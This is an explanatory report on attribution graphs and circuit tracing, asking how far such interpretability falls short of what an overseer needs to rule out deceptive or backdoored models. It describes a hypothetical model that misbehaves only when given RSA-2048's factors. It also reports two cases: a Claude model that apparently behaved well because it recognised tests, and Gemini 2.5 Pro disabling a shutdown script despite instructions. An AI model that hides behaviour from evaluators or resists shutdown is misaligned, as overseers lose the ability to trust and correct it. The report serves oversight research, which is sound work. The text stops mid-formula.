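# How much of a model's cognition attribution graphs explain, compared with what full oversight would require

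## What circuit tracing is and why an overseer would want it

Circuit tracing is a technique for working out how a language model arrived at a particular word of its output. It replaces part of the model with a more readable network, then draws a graph, called an attribution graph, of the steps that lead from the prompt to that word. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic published it in March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to describe what happens inside neural networks in terms people can follow.

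Circuit tracing explains some of what a model does on some prompts. An overseer is the person, team or AI-assisted team that must judge whether a model is safe to train further or to deploy. That judgment must also cover prompts nobody has tried, because the model will receive them and even one catastrophic response may be unacceptable. This report examines how far a partial explanation of some prompts is from what an overseer needs to judge the whole model.

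### What a language model computes

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters, and predicts the next token. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software around the model picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. An answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred such runs, and an attribution graph covers one of them.

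Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. At the start, this list encodes little more than the token itself. It then passes through a series of layers, each of which computes something from the list and adds the result back in, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones. After the final layer, the model predicts the next token from the list at the last position.

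The stack alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one position to another. For example, at the end of a sentence about Dallas, an attention layer can fetch what earlier layers wrote at the word "Dallas". The attention pattern is how strongly each position draws on each earlier one, and the model computes it anew for every prompt. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work within a single position. They consist of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the list and, if the sum is high enough, adds its own fixed pattern of numbers to the stream.

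Training sets those weights by adjusting them in tiny steps, over an enormous amount of text, to improve the model's predictions. No engineer chooses them, and training leaves no record of what any of them is for. Lindsey and colleagues compare this to biology, where evolution follows simple principles and produces very intricate organisms.

### Neurons, superposition and features

A natural first way to interpret an MLP layer is to look at what the inputs that activate each neuron have in common. Researchers had some success with this in vision models, but it works badly in language models because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things.

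The usual explanation is superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Suppose two neurons represent three concepts. One concept could switch on the first neuron, another could switch on the second, and the third could switch on both. A later layer can distinguish the three as long as they rarely occur together. But a person who studies either neuron alone will find it active on two unrelated kinds of text and will struggle to say what it means.

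Researchers introduced features to undo this mixing. They train a separate network to imitate the output of the MLP layers, with a penalty that keeps nearly all of its units inactive on any given input. A unit that is active on few inputs is more likely to represent one thing. These units are called features, and many of them match something recognisable, such as a particular word, a sentiment, a US state, or even a rhyme planned for the end of a line of verse. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A person names a feature by reading passages on which it is active. The names are rough, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the notion of a feature itself "remains fuzzy".

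A list of active features doesn't explain the model's answer, either. If a "Texas" feature is active, the overseer learns that the model represents Texas somewhere, but not whether this affected the answer. Circuit tracing adds the connections by showing which features raised or lowered others, and which pushed the output towards the word the model produced.

### Why an overseer would look inside

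The ordinary way to judge a model is to give it test prompts and grade the answers. The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* argues that a pass only places the model in a class of policies that look alike on that test and may behave quite differently elsewhere. This matters more when the model can tell tests from real use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now do this more commonly, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) replicated the ability across 37 open models from seven families, so it is not limited to the most advanced systems. The study treats whether a model detects a test and whether it behaves differently as a result as separate questions. Still, an overseer who has only the answers cannot tell whether a model behaves well in general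 or only when tested.

Research on how to train very capable models also led, by a different route, to the need to see inside them. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a training signal for tasks too large for any one person to judge, such as managing the security of a big computer network. In its method, iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the results into a final answer. The model then trains to produce that final answer directly, which makes it a better assistant, so the person and the new copies can handle harder questions in the next round. On five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network, models trained this way learned almost as quickly as models trained on known correct answers.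 However, a hand-written program stood in for the person, so the experiments don't show whether people can break up real tasks this way.

The model learns to copy the team's answer, but not necessarily how the team reached it. Christiano and colleagues expected the trained model to use a procedure of its own, and they counted this as an advantage, since tackling a problem whole is often more efficient than solving it in pieces. The drawback for an overseer is that a person could follow how the team divided up the question, but nobody has seen the steps of the model that replaces the team. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) discusses versions of amplification that include inspection of the model. In these, the stronger system, a person with access to the model, uses transparency tools and adversarial attacks to look for deceptive or otherwise catastrophic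 behaviour, which requires seeing why the model acts as it does.

In his earlier essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger requires the overseer to know more about the model than the model itself does. This condition draws on Paul Christiano's attempt in *Towards formalizing universality* to define when one system is better informed than a computation it judges. Hubinger thought a deceptive model might still hide its deception from a stronger overseer, and that the outcome probably depends heavily on the overseer's transparency tools. Circuit tracing is one candidate. Lindsey and colleagues report that it can sometimes flag worrying steps in a model's internal reasoning that aren't clear from its responses.

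### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Their introductory example is much more innocent. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

Two different computations could produce that answer. The model might get from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas to its capital. Or it might have seen enough similar sentences in training to associate "Dallas" and "capital" directly with "Austin", without using Texas. Grading the answer can't show which one the model used. This is a harmless example of the problem an overseer faces.

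To find out, Lindsey and colleagues computed the attribution graph for the prompt and merged related features by hand into groups. In the simplified graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes naming some capital. The Texas and "say a capital" groups together activate a "say Austin" group, which raises the score of "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct route from Dallas to "Austin" that doesn't pass through Texas. The model appears to use both routes, so the two explanations are compatible.

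The graph describes the readable substitute, however, which can reach the right answer in a different way from the original model. The researchers therefore tested the original model by suppressing one group of features at a time, forcing it to a negative multiple of its normal activity, and measuring what else changed. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas and "say Austin" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with words that weren't capitals. They had fixed their labels and groups before taking these measurements, so they could not have relabelled the features to suit the results.

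The researchers then ran the same analysis on a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found California features where the Texas features had been. They returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state in the middle should not have produced the capital of California. The swap is therefore good evidence that the intermediate step is real and can control the answer. It is weaker evidence of how much of the ordinary answer ran through Texas and how much through the shortcut, because the experimenters chose how strongly to intervene. Some other swaps, in which the new features stood for something other than a US state, needed a stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues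 suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the mechanism.

### What "coverage" can mean

How complete the explanation of the Dallas prompt is depends on what one counts, so we can't simply treat it as one small part of the model finished, with the rest to be explained the same way.

Coverage of prompts is the share of the prompts researchers try for which the graph gives a satisfying account. Dallas counts as a success, and Lindsey and colleagues report success on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That doesn't mean they understand a quarter of what the model computes, because even on a successful prompt the features miss some of the computation, which enters the graph only as unexplained error. Pruning, which cuts the graph down to its most important parts, removes more, and grouping features by hand loses further detail. Coverage of computation within a prompt is the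 share of the computation that remains explained, and it can be low even when the account is convincing. Lindsey and colleagues say that even in their successful cases, the findings they highlight capture only "a small fraction of the mechanisms of the model".

A separate difficulty is that the graphs don't cover every kind of mechanism. The substitute replaces the MLP layers but keeps the original attention layers, and takes the attention patterns for each prompt as given. Ameisen and colleagues say that their graphs therefore explain what information moves between positions, but not why the model moved it. In the Dallas case, the graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not what caused the attention layers to move it there. Tracing more prompts in the same way won't provide that explanation. If some behaviour depends mainly on where the model attends,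 the graphs could miss its cause on every prompt where it occurs.

An overseer also needs coverage of possible inputs, and one graph covers very few of them. To see what happens when one word of the prompt is changed to "Oakland", the researchers had to run the analysis again. The second graph had the same shape, which is encouraging, and they suspect that the mechanisms they describe operate well beyond their examples, though they say they cannot guarantee it. Once the model is in use, people will give it inputs that nobody could have listed or traced in advance, and the overseer's judgement has to hold for those as well.

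## What judging all of a model's cognition would require

No single source sets out a test for whether an overseer can judge all of a model's cognition on every input that matters. This report calls that requirement the full-oversight standard, which is not an established term. Most of its parts come from two 2019 essays, Christiano's on universality and Hubinger's on relaxed adversarial training. Christiano and Hubinger were both considering models more capable than the people supervising them, and asked what would be enough to oversee such models rather than what was possible at the time.

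### Behaviour that is never catastrophic

The overseer first needs to know what to look for. A high average score is too weak a standard, since a model can do well on almost every input and still do something disastrous on a rare one, but flawless work is too much to ask. Christiano proposed a property in between, acceptability, which Hubinger adopts in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. It has to meet two conditions. First, we must be satisfied with any model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average. Second, requiring a model to always behave acceptably must not make a hard training problem much harder.

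The first condition pushes towards a strict definition of acceptability and the second towards a lenient one. Hubinger counts honest mistakes and failing to do anything interesting as acceptable. So a model that writes faulty code because it misread the request has behaved acceptably, while one that plants a weakness in the code for later use has not. He suggests that acceptability might include not deceiving people, or staying open to correction by them, but he doesn't settle on a definition. He assumes that the difference between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour is clear enough for a model to learn.

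Hubinger expects any safe system to include something like a training penalty for unacceptable behaviour, but he doesn't think that is sufficient. Acceptability has to hold in the worst case, while the penalty gives a guarantee only about the average case, and only if the inputs in deployment resemble those in training. A model that plans may also end up with a different objective from the one that training rewarded. In new situations, it might then keep its skill at planning but not its good behaviour, and competently pursue the wrong objective.

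### Knowing everything the model knows

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano addresses how much the overseer must know to make this judgment. He compares the beliefs of a question-answering system, which here is the overseer, with those of any computation it has to judge, such as a language model.

We can find out what the overseer believes by asking it. The model may not answer honestly, or may not answer questions at all, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of inferring the model's beliefs. For example, we can show a chess program a position, assume it is trying to win, and infer from its move which line of play it rates as better. We can do the same for one part of a larger computation. Different methods will ascribe different beliefs to the same program, and the overseer has to be better informed than the program under every reasonable method.

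"Better informed" can't mean more accurate on every question, because a badly informed system sometimes guesses right. Christiano therefore brings in a third party, who decides which of the two to trust. The overseer dominates the model, from this third party's point of view, if the following equation holds for every X and every Φ:

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

- E stands for the expectations of the third party, such as the engineers who will rely on the overseer.
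- E₁ stands for the overseer's expectations, and E₂ for the expectations ascribed to the model.
- X is any quantity with a bounded range. It could be 1 if a piece of code contains a backdoor and 0 if it doesn't, in which case its expectation is simply the probability of a backdoor.
- Φ is a fact about E₁ and E₂ that the engineers might learn, and the vertical bar means "given". Christiano restricts Φ to facts that are simple to define and that depend, roughly speaking, on approximate values of a limited number of expectations. Otherwise the definition could run into paradoxes when X concerns the overseer or the model itself.

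Suppose the engineers learn that the overseer puts the probability of a backdoor at 10%, and that the beliefs ascribed to the model imply 90%. These two facts are Φ. The right-hand side of the equation is the overseer's estimate, 10%. The left-hand side is the engineers' own estimate after learning Φ, and dominance requires that to be 10% as well. The overseer's estimate must therefore already account for all the useful information in the beliefs ascribed to the model. If the engineers would move towards 90%, they think those beliefs reflect something about the code that the overseer missed, and the equation fails.

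No fixed overseer can do this for every computation, because someone can always build a more sophisticated computation. Christiano therefore lets the overseer grow with the system it judges, and hopes it need only be slightly more powerful than that system. He calls an overseer ascription universal if it meets the condition for every computation. In the practical version, the overseer can also use the computation itself as a hint, for example by looking at a network's weights and activations throughout training. It would use interpretability tools to do this.

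The condition is hardest to meet when nobody designed the reasoning that the overseer has to match. Christiano describes a computation that searches through simple programs, keeps one that labels a set of training images well, and runs it on a new image. Nobody wrote the heuristics in that program, one of which might detect a curve that often appears in pictures of dogs. Because the heuristics worked on the training images, we have reason to trust what they imply about the new one, even if we can't follow them. An overseer that ignores them because they are opaque lacks information that the program uses. Training a language model is a similar kind of search, so the model's overseer would have to understand what the learned heuristics imply.

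Christiano gives two examples of how an overseer might catch up. Suppose the winning program makes deductions from the assumption that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. The overseer can follow the deductions through the training examples, see that the assumption explains the known answers, and adopt it. A harder case is a program that simulates a room atom by atom, with Alice and Bob inside. Its calculations imply a good deal about the two people, but only in terms of atoms. The overseer must find a translation from atoms to people, and can test it by checking whether it explains known facts about Alice and Bob.

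Christiano presents the definition as preliminary and leaves open what makes a way of ascribing beliefs reasonable. Whether an overseer qualifies also depends on who the third party is, so an overseer might satisfy a developer's engineers but not a user who knows something the overseer doesn't. Dominance only means that the engineers don't *expect* the model to trick the overseer. Christiano thinks this is good enough because it removes the reason they had to worry, though he would still look for other reasons to worry. None of the practical overseers he lists, including a hierarchy of people equipped with interpretability tools, seemed likely to qualify without further ideas.

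Hubinger thinks full dominance is a somewhat stronger requirement than necessary, because the overseer only has to be better informed than the model on questions that matter for oversight. But most of those questions are about the model's own internal structure, where the model seems to have the advantage, so narrowing the requirement helps less than one might hope.

### Four conditions on the overseer

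In the training scheme that Hubinger's essay describes, the overseer consists of an adversary and an estimator, and an amplified version of the model, such as a person who can consult it, fills both roles. The adversary searches for situations where the model would behave unacceptably, and may use pseudo-inputs, which are descriptions of situations that nobody can write out in full. The estimator then judges how likely the situation is to arise in deployment, and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if it does. The model's penalty is the product of these two probabilities.

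Let ε be the largest probability of unacceptable behaviour during deployment that the developer will tolerate. Hubinger lists four conditions:

1. If the overseer puts the probability below ε, the true probability is below ε.
2. If a model's true probability is above ε, there is some description of a situation that would convince the overseer of this.
3. The adversary can find such a description without too much difficulty.
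4. There is a model that is not too hard to find and that the overseer can confidently place below ε.

To meet the first condition, which concerns calibration, the overseer needs a good idea of what counts as unacceptable and what the model will encounter in deployment. It can be vague about most situations, as long as this doesn't keep its overall estimate above ε for every model.

The next two requirements are easier to meet than they look, because the overseer should start out unsure. It only has to avoid becoming confident that a bad model is good, which is easier than proving that the model is bad. If a model is opaque, the adversary can point to any failure that the visible parts don't rule out. The model should pass only if it is transparent enough that the overseer would have noticed a problem.

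The fourth condition, which Hubinger considers the most critical, is that a developer must be able to find, at a reasonable cost, a model that is competent, acceptable and transparent enough for the overseer to verify that it is acceptable. Without this condition, an overseer could meet the first three just by distrusting every model, which would make it useless. Hubinger gives his scheme little chance if no transparency method can satisfy the fourth condition.

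An attribution graph that exposes one worrying step in a model's reasoning could help an overseer meet the second and third conditions. To clear a model, the overseer also needs to know that no such step occurs elsewhere in its reasoning.

### The factors of RSA-2048

Hubinger borrows an example from Christiano to show why testing can't provide this assurance. RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, is the product of two large primes that nobody has published. In the example, a model behaves well unless its input contains these primes.

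The model can check a prompt for the prime factors of RSA-2048 with little computation, by multiplying two numbers in the prompt and comparing the product with RSA-2048. But a tester who wants to trigger the bad behaviour must first factor RSA-2048. Each prime has about 309 digits, so guessing is hopeless. The tester could run the model on a trillion prompts and see only the answers a safe model would give. Ordinary adversarial training can't remove the behaviour either, because no training prompt triggers it and there is nothing to penalise. If somebody later publishes the factors and they appear in prompts, the model will misbehave.

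The same problem arises with any condition that is easier to recognise than to produce. Hubinger's other example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. When he wrote, nobody had proved it, so a tester could not even show that such an input existed.

The dangerous prompt is easy to describe, though, as "a prompt that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer must still judge how the model would respond without running it on that prompt, and looking inside the model could help. Some part of the network has to check for the factors, even on ordinary prompts, or it would miss them when they came. An overseer that found this check could investigate its purpose without knowing the factors. Hubinger adds that a condition shouldn't affect the model's behaviour if the model can't test for it. The overseer can therefore concentrate on conditions the model can recognise,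 and an overseer that knows everything the model knows should know which those are. But the part of the network that produces the misbehaviour can stay inactive until the factors appear, so a record of what is active on ordinary prompts could easily omit it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that testers also can't use inputs that give a model a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, because the only direct way to see whether the model takes the opportunity is to let it. Developers must therefore infer from safe inputs how a model will behave on dangerous ones, a problem he calls "generalization without room for mistakes." As models become more capable, fewer inputs are safe to try.

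Hubinger describes two more cases that an overseer would need to handle. First, a model may be harmless only because it hasn't yet worked out that deception would serve its objective. It could change with more time to think or more information, so the overseer has to judge what it would become as well as what it is. Second, a model might learn to predict what its overseer will object to, which could help it behave well or help it misbehave when the overseer won't notice. Hubinger suggests that the overseer could study the model's training history to see how it learned to make these predictions.

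### What the overseer would have to establish

Put together, these arguments give a checklist of six items.

- All relevant inputs. The judgment must hold wherever the model will be used. Christiano's first condition on acceptability says that the model must *always* behave acceptably, and Hubinger asks for an understanding of what it would do in situations, such as the RSA-2048 one, that nobody can stage.
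- All relevant computation. Under Christiano's definition, the overseer must match the beliefs one could ascribe to any part of the model. Hubinger narrows this to whatever bears on acceptability.
- The model's real mechanism. Christiano notes that two computations can produce identical estimates when only one deserves trust, for instance because the other has a lucky guess written into it. Hubinger wants the overseer to know which factors most affect the model's decisions and, if the model searches over strategies, how it chooses among them.
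- A correct human-level description. Christiano's simulated room supports this item. An overseer that can follow every atom but can't say what Bob is doing doesn't know everything the simulation implies.
- Resistance to being misled. Hubinger's second condition fails if a bad model can persuade the overseer that it is acceptable.
- Calibrated error rates. Hubinger's first condition requires that when the overseer puts the risk below ε, the risk really is below ε.

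The third item has the least direct support, because dominance is a condition on what the overseer expects, and an overseer could in principle have the right expectations with a wrong picture of how the model works. The RSA-2048 case is still a good reason to include the item. An account of that model that left out the check for the primes would correctly predict its behaviour on every prompt anyone could test.

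### Where less might be enough

This is a very high bar, and even Hubinger doesn't require an overseer that could judge every possible model. Training changes a model in small steps, so the overseer only has to work on models that training could reach. Suppose a trusted model needs at least *r* steps to turn into one that could fool the overseer. An overseer built from the trusted version can then inspect the model after *r* − 1 steps. If it finds a problem, it searches the versions in between for the point where the problem entered, and training resumes from just before that point in a way that fixes the problem. If the plan works, training never produces a thoroughly deceptive model, which might defeat the overseer.

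This makes it much easier for the overseer to avoid being misled, because it never faces the most deceptive models. But it has to inspect the model repeatedly during training, so its tools can't be too resource-intensive. The developer also needs a safe estimate of *r*, which Hubinger assumes is available. The intermediate models still have to be acceptable on inputs that nobody can produce.

The requirement to cover all relevant inputs can also be relaxed. Carlsmith observes that a model only needs to behave safely on the inputs it will actually meet, not on every dangerous input imaginable. He thinks we can learn a lot from behaviour, too. We can be confident that a close friend wouldn't kill us given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance and we have never looked inside their brain. Researchers can run far more experiments on an AI system than on a person, and can see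 how its behaviour changes with its training. Carlsmith suggests we might have to rely heavily on this kind of behavioural science, since superhuman systems may think in concepts that people can't grasp. But he sees faked good behaviour as a problem for this evidence, and wants to rule it out first.

Another option is to look for one bad property and leave the rest of the model unexplained. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has described checking for deception as "a much lower bar than fully auditing a model". He thought it might be possible just by identifying the features and circuits in random parts of a model. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a critical essay that quotes him, is sceptical that explaining a randomly chosen circuit would help with deception. The scepticism seems right if the aim is to rule deception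 out, because a random sample of a network could easily miss the one small part that checks for the factors of RSA-2048. An overseer looking for a single property would have less to understand about each part, but would still need to examine every part.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda argues for combining interpretability with behavioural testing because they tend to fail in different ways. He doubts that either will give highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. If each of two methods missed one bad model in ten, and their misses were independent, together they would miss one in a hundred. The benefit shrinks if the same model can fool both. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda adds that confidence in early systems might make developers more confident in the next generation,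 though he is unsure.

### The dispute over what to aim for

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability should try to meet a standard like this. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, comes fairly close to saying that it should. He wants something like an MRI scan for AI, a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that would let users get around safeguards. He wrote that Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and that he would bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

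His main argument is that other evidence fails where the stakes are highest. Asking a model whether it is deceptive is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists. He considers it "basically unacceptable" to be totally ignorant of how highly autonomous systems work when they are central to the economy and national security. He also expects partial progress to help, since each advance makes it easier to look inside models and diagnose their problems. As an early sign of this, he describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and others tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools.

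A scan that detects most problems would be very useful but would still fall short of full oversight. It could miss problems that a model was hiding or that only appear on inputs nobody has tried. Amodei writes that Anthropic had identified over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team no longer aims to reverse-engineer models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team's paper, argues that researchers should choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task on current models that measures progress on it, and use the simplest method that works. Its leading example comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero because the model had become much better at recognising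 tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction as the model ran, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. The direction worked better than features from sparse autoencoders, an established method for splitting a model's activity into readable parts.

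This is the best evidence for the pragmatic approach. The researchers understood little of the model's internals and still found a problem that the ordinary tests had missed. But subtracting the direction only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so 8% isn't a reliable estimate of how it would behave in real use. Meeting Hubinger's fourth condition, that the overseer can confidently clear some model, would also require much more understanding than finding a fault does.

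Google DeepMind's team also has reasons to think that complete reverse engineering is out of reach for now. Models spread concepts across layers as well as neurons. They increasingly work through long exchanges and use outside tools, so there is more to explain. The readable substitutes for a model's activity still have significant errors, with no sign that these will disappear. When a researcher disables one component, others may compensate, which is called self-repair, and the experiment then misleads the researcher about what the disabled component was doing. The team doesn't rule out complete reverse engineering with more time, and regards it as one bet among several. It wants to judge the approach by what people can do with the results rather than by the size of the approximation error.

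The team has also explained model behaviour with simple methods. It found that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while solving maths problems, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers investigated by reading the model's written reasoning, without needing to trace a circuit. The model appeared to be confused about which instruction took priority, and when they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it complied every time.

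*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes the pragmatic approach, arguing that if interpretability methods have to beat simpler ones on a metric, the work that survives will be whatever scored well, whether or not it produced any understanding. In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter asks how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the practical effects of a theory before inventing it. Another replies that most progress comes from small improvements, which can substantially reduce the risk from AI without a complete theory of intelligence.

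Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the larger aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to debugging with print statements, which give a programmer a few scattered facts at a time. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing, and often reveals that the programmer's assumptions were wrong. Seeing the internal workings matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as with a model that is well-behaved and one that is only pretending to be. Gao also expects understanding to last longer, because developers who know why a safety method works have a better idea of when a new kind of model will break it.

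Gao agrees that the field needs ways to measure progress and thinks it has them. For example, researchers can replace a feature's activity with what their written explanation predicts and see whether the model performs as well as before. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures he can think of, so the field has to use weaker ones for now. It has improved a lot on one of these, the size of the circuit needed to explain a behaviour. In 2022 researchers explained a simple language behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in small models that it trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. He sees circuit tracing as another route to full understanding, one that gives up some rigour to work on the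 most capable models.

One commenter on Gao's essay thinks humans can't fully understand a model, even in principle, because models absorb so much of the world's detail that no person can hold it all. Answering one question at a time doesn't solve the problem, because a perfect answer requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model would overturn it. People who share Gao's view could aim instead for answers that are merely much more dependable than those of other methods. The commenter used to be optimistic about this weaker goal but now thinks complications such as self-repair make it hard in practice, and doesn't see why anyone would still call it ambitious.

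Another commenter defends Gao by noting a limit of the pragmatic methods. If developers use a warning signal to decide how to train a model, they favour models whose problems the signal misses. Better understanding might let them correct the cause of a problem, and might be harder for a model to evade. This commenter still calls the current ambitious projects only "reasonably promising", meaning they could produce something useful after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour.

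## How an attribution graph is built

Some steps of circuit tracing are exact, and others are less rigorous. Researchers first train a readable substitute for the model's MLP layers, once per model. For each prompt, they then correct the substitute so that it reproduces the model's output, calculate how its parts affect one another, and cut the result down until a person can read it. Training the substitute needs some judgement, the calculation needs almost none, and reading the result needs a lot.

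### The cross-layer transcoder

The substitute is a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. It has as many layers as the model, and each layer contains a large set of features. A feature takes its input from the residual stream at its own layer and, when active, contributes to the estimated MLP output at that layer and every later one.

Two equations describe this for one token position:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

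ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

In the first equation, x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ. The encoder, W_enc(ℓ), has one row of weights for each feature. Multiplying it by x(ℓ) gives each feature's preactivation, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream. JumpReLU leaves a preactivation unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. With a threshold of 1, for example, 0.9 becomes 0 and 4 stays 4. The results, a(ℓ), are that layer's feature activations.

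In the second equation, each decoder W_dec(k→ℓ) turns the activations from layer k into a contribution to the MLP output at layer ℓ. The contributions add up to ŷ(ℓ), the CLT's estimate of the true output y(ℓ).

A simpler design, the per-layer transcoder, lets each feature contribute only at its own layer. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needs a separate decoder for every pair of layers, but it gives shorter graphs because models often strengthen the same signal over many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders produced a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The CLT reduced these to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but it hides any step-by-step strengthening of the signal in the original model.

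Training adjusts all the encoders and decoders together to minimise the sum of two quantities:

L_MSE = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i(ℓ)‖ · a_i(ℓ))

L_MSE is the reconstruction loss. At each layer, it sums the squared differences between the estimated and true MLP outputs. On its own, this loss would not limit how many features are active at once, and the features could become as mixed as the neurons they replace.

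L_sparsity discourages this by adding a penalty for each active feature. Here a_i(ℓ) is the activation of feature i in layer ℓ, and ‖W_dec,i(ℓ)‖ is the overall size of what the feature adds to the MLP outputs per unit of activation. Without the second factor, training could avoid the penalty by shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoders to compensate. tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, with tanh(1) about 0.76 and tanh(3) about 0.995. So increasing an already strong activation adds almost nothing to the penalty, while switching on another feature can add up to λ. The constant c sets how soon the penalty levels off, and λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy.

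Neither quantity rewards the CLT for working the way the MLP layers do or for having simple connections between features. Ameisen and colleagues want both properties but don't train for them directly.

The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for Claude 3.5 Haiku and for 18L, a small 18-layer research model. The smallest CLTs had 300,000 features across all layers, while the largest had 10 million for 18L and 30 million for Haiku. Human judgement plays a part even at this stage, because the researchers aimed for at most a few hundred active features per token after early trials suggested that this gave readable graphs.

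Training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip. Universities can train smaller ones. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports training one with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, in 17 hours on eight H100s.

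Researchers outside Anthropic can also skip this step. In May 2025, the company released software for building the graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, a package for the same purpose, lists ready-made transcoders for open models with up to 27 billion parameters, although those for the largest models are per-layer.

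### Matching the model on one prompt

The replacement model keeps the original model's attention layers but replaces its MLP layers with the CLT. At each layer, it computes the CLT's features and uses the CLT's estimate of the MLP output. An error in one layer changes the input to the next, so the CLT receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. The errors build up, and the replacement model often predicts a different token from the original.

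To study a particular prompt, researchers build a local replacement model by running the original model on the prompt and using its recorded internal values to make two corrections. At every layer and token position, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's estimate. They also hold the attention patterns and the normalisation at their recorded values. Normalisation divides the numbers in the residual stream by a measure of their overall size before a layer uses them.

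The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on the prompt it was built for, including the probability of every token, because the corrections add whatever the CLT's estimates miss. Suppose one number in an MLP output is 7. If the CLT estimates 4, the correction is 3, and if it estimates 0, the correction is 7. Even a CLT with no active features would match the original perfectly, because the corrections would supply every MLP output. The match is therefore no evidence that anyone understands the model. To judge that, an overseer needs to know how much of the computation runs through the features and how much the corrections had to supply.

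The corrections also apply to only one prompt. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used the same construction in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* to study whether open models plan ahead. They point out that the local model behaves identically to the original model only on the prompt it was built for, since the errors are specific to that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, such as a tangent line, which meets a curve at one point and moves away from it elsewhere.

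### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph describes how the local replacement model reaches its output. Ameisen and colleagues use four types of node:

- Output nodes are candidates for the next token. The graph includes the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to 95%, up to a maximum of ten.
- Feature nodes are active features. A feature that is active at three positions in the prompt gets three nodes.
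- Token nodes are the tokens of the prompt as they enter the model.
- Error nodes are the corrections to the MLP outputs.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the CLT doesn't explain where the errors come from. A researcher who follows a path back to an error node can't trace it any further.

An edge shows the direct effect of a source node s on a later target node t. Its weight is

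A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

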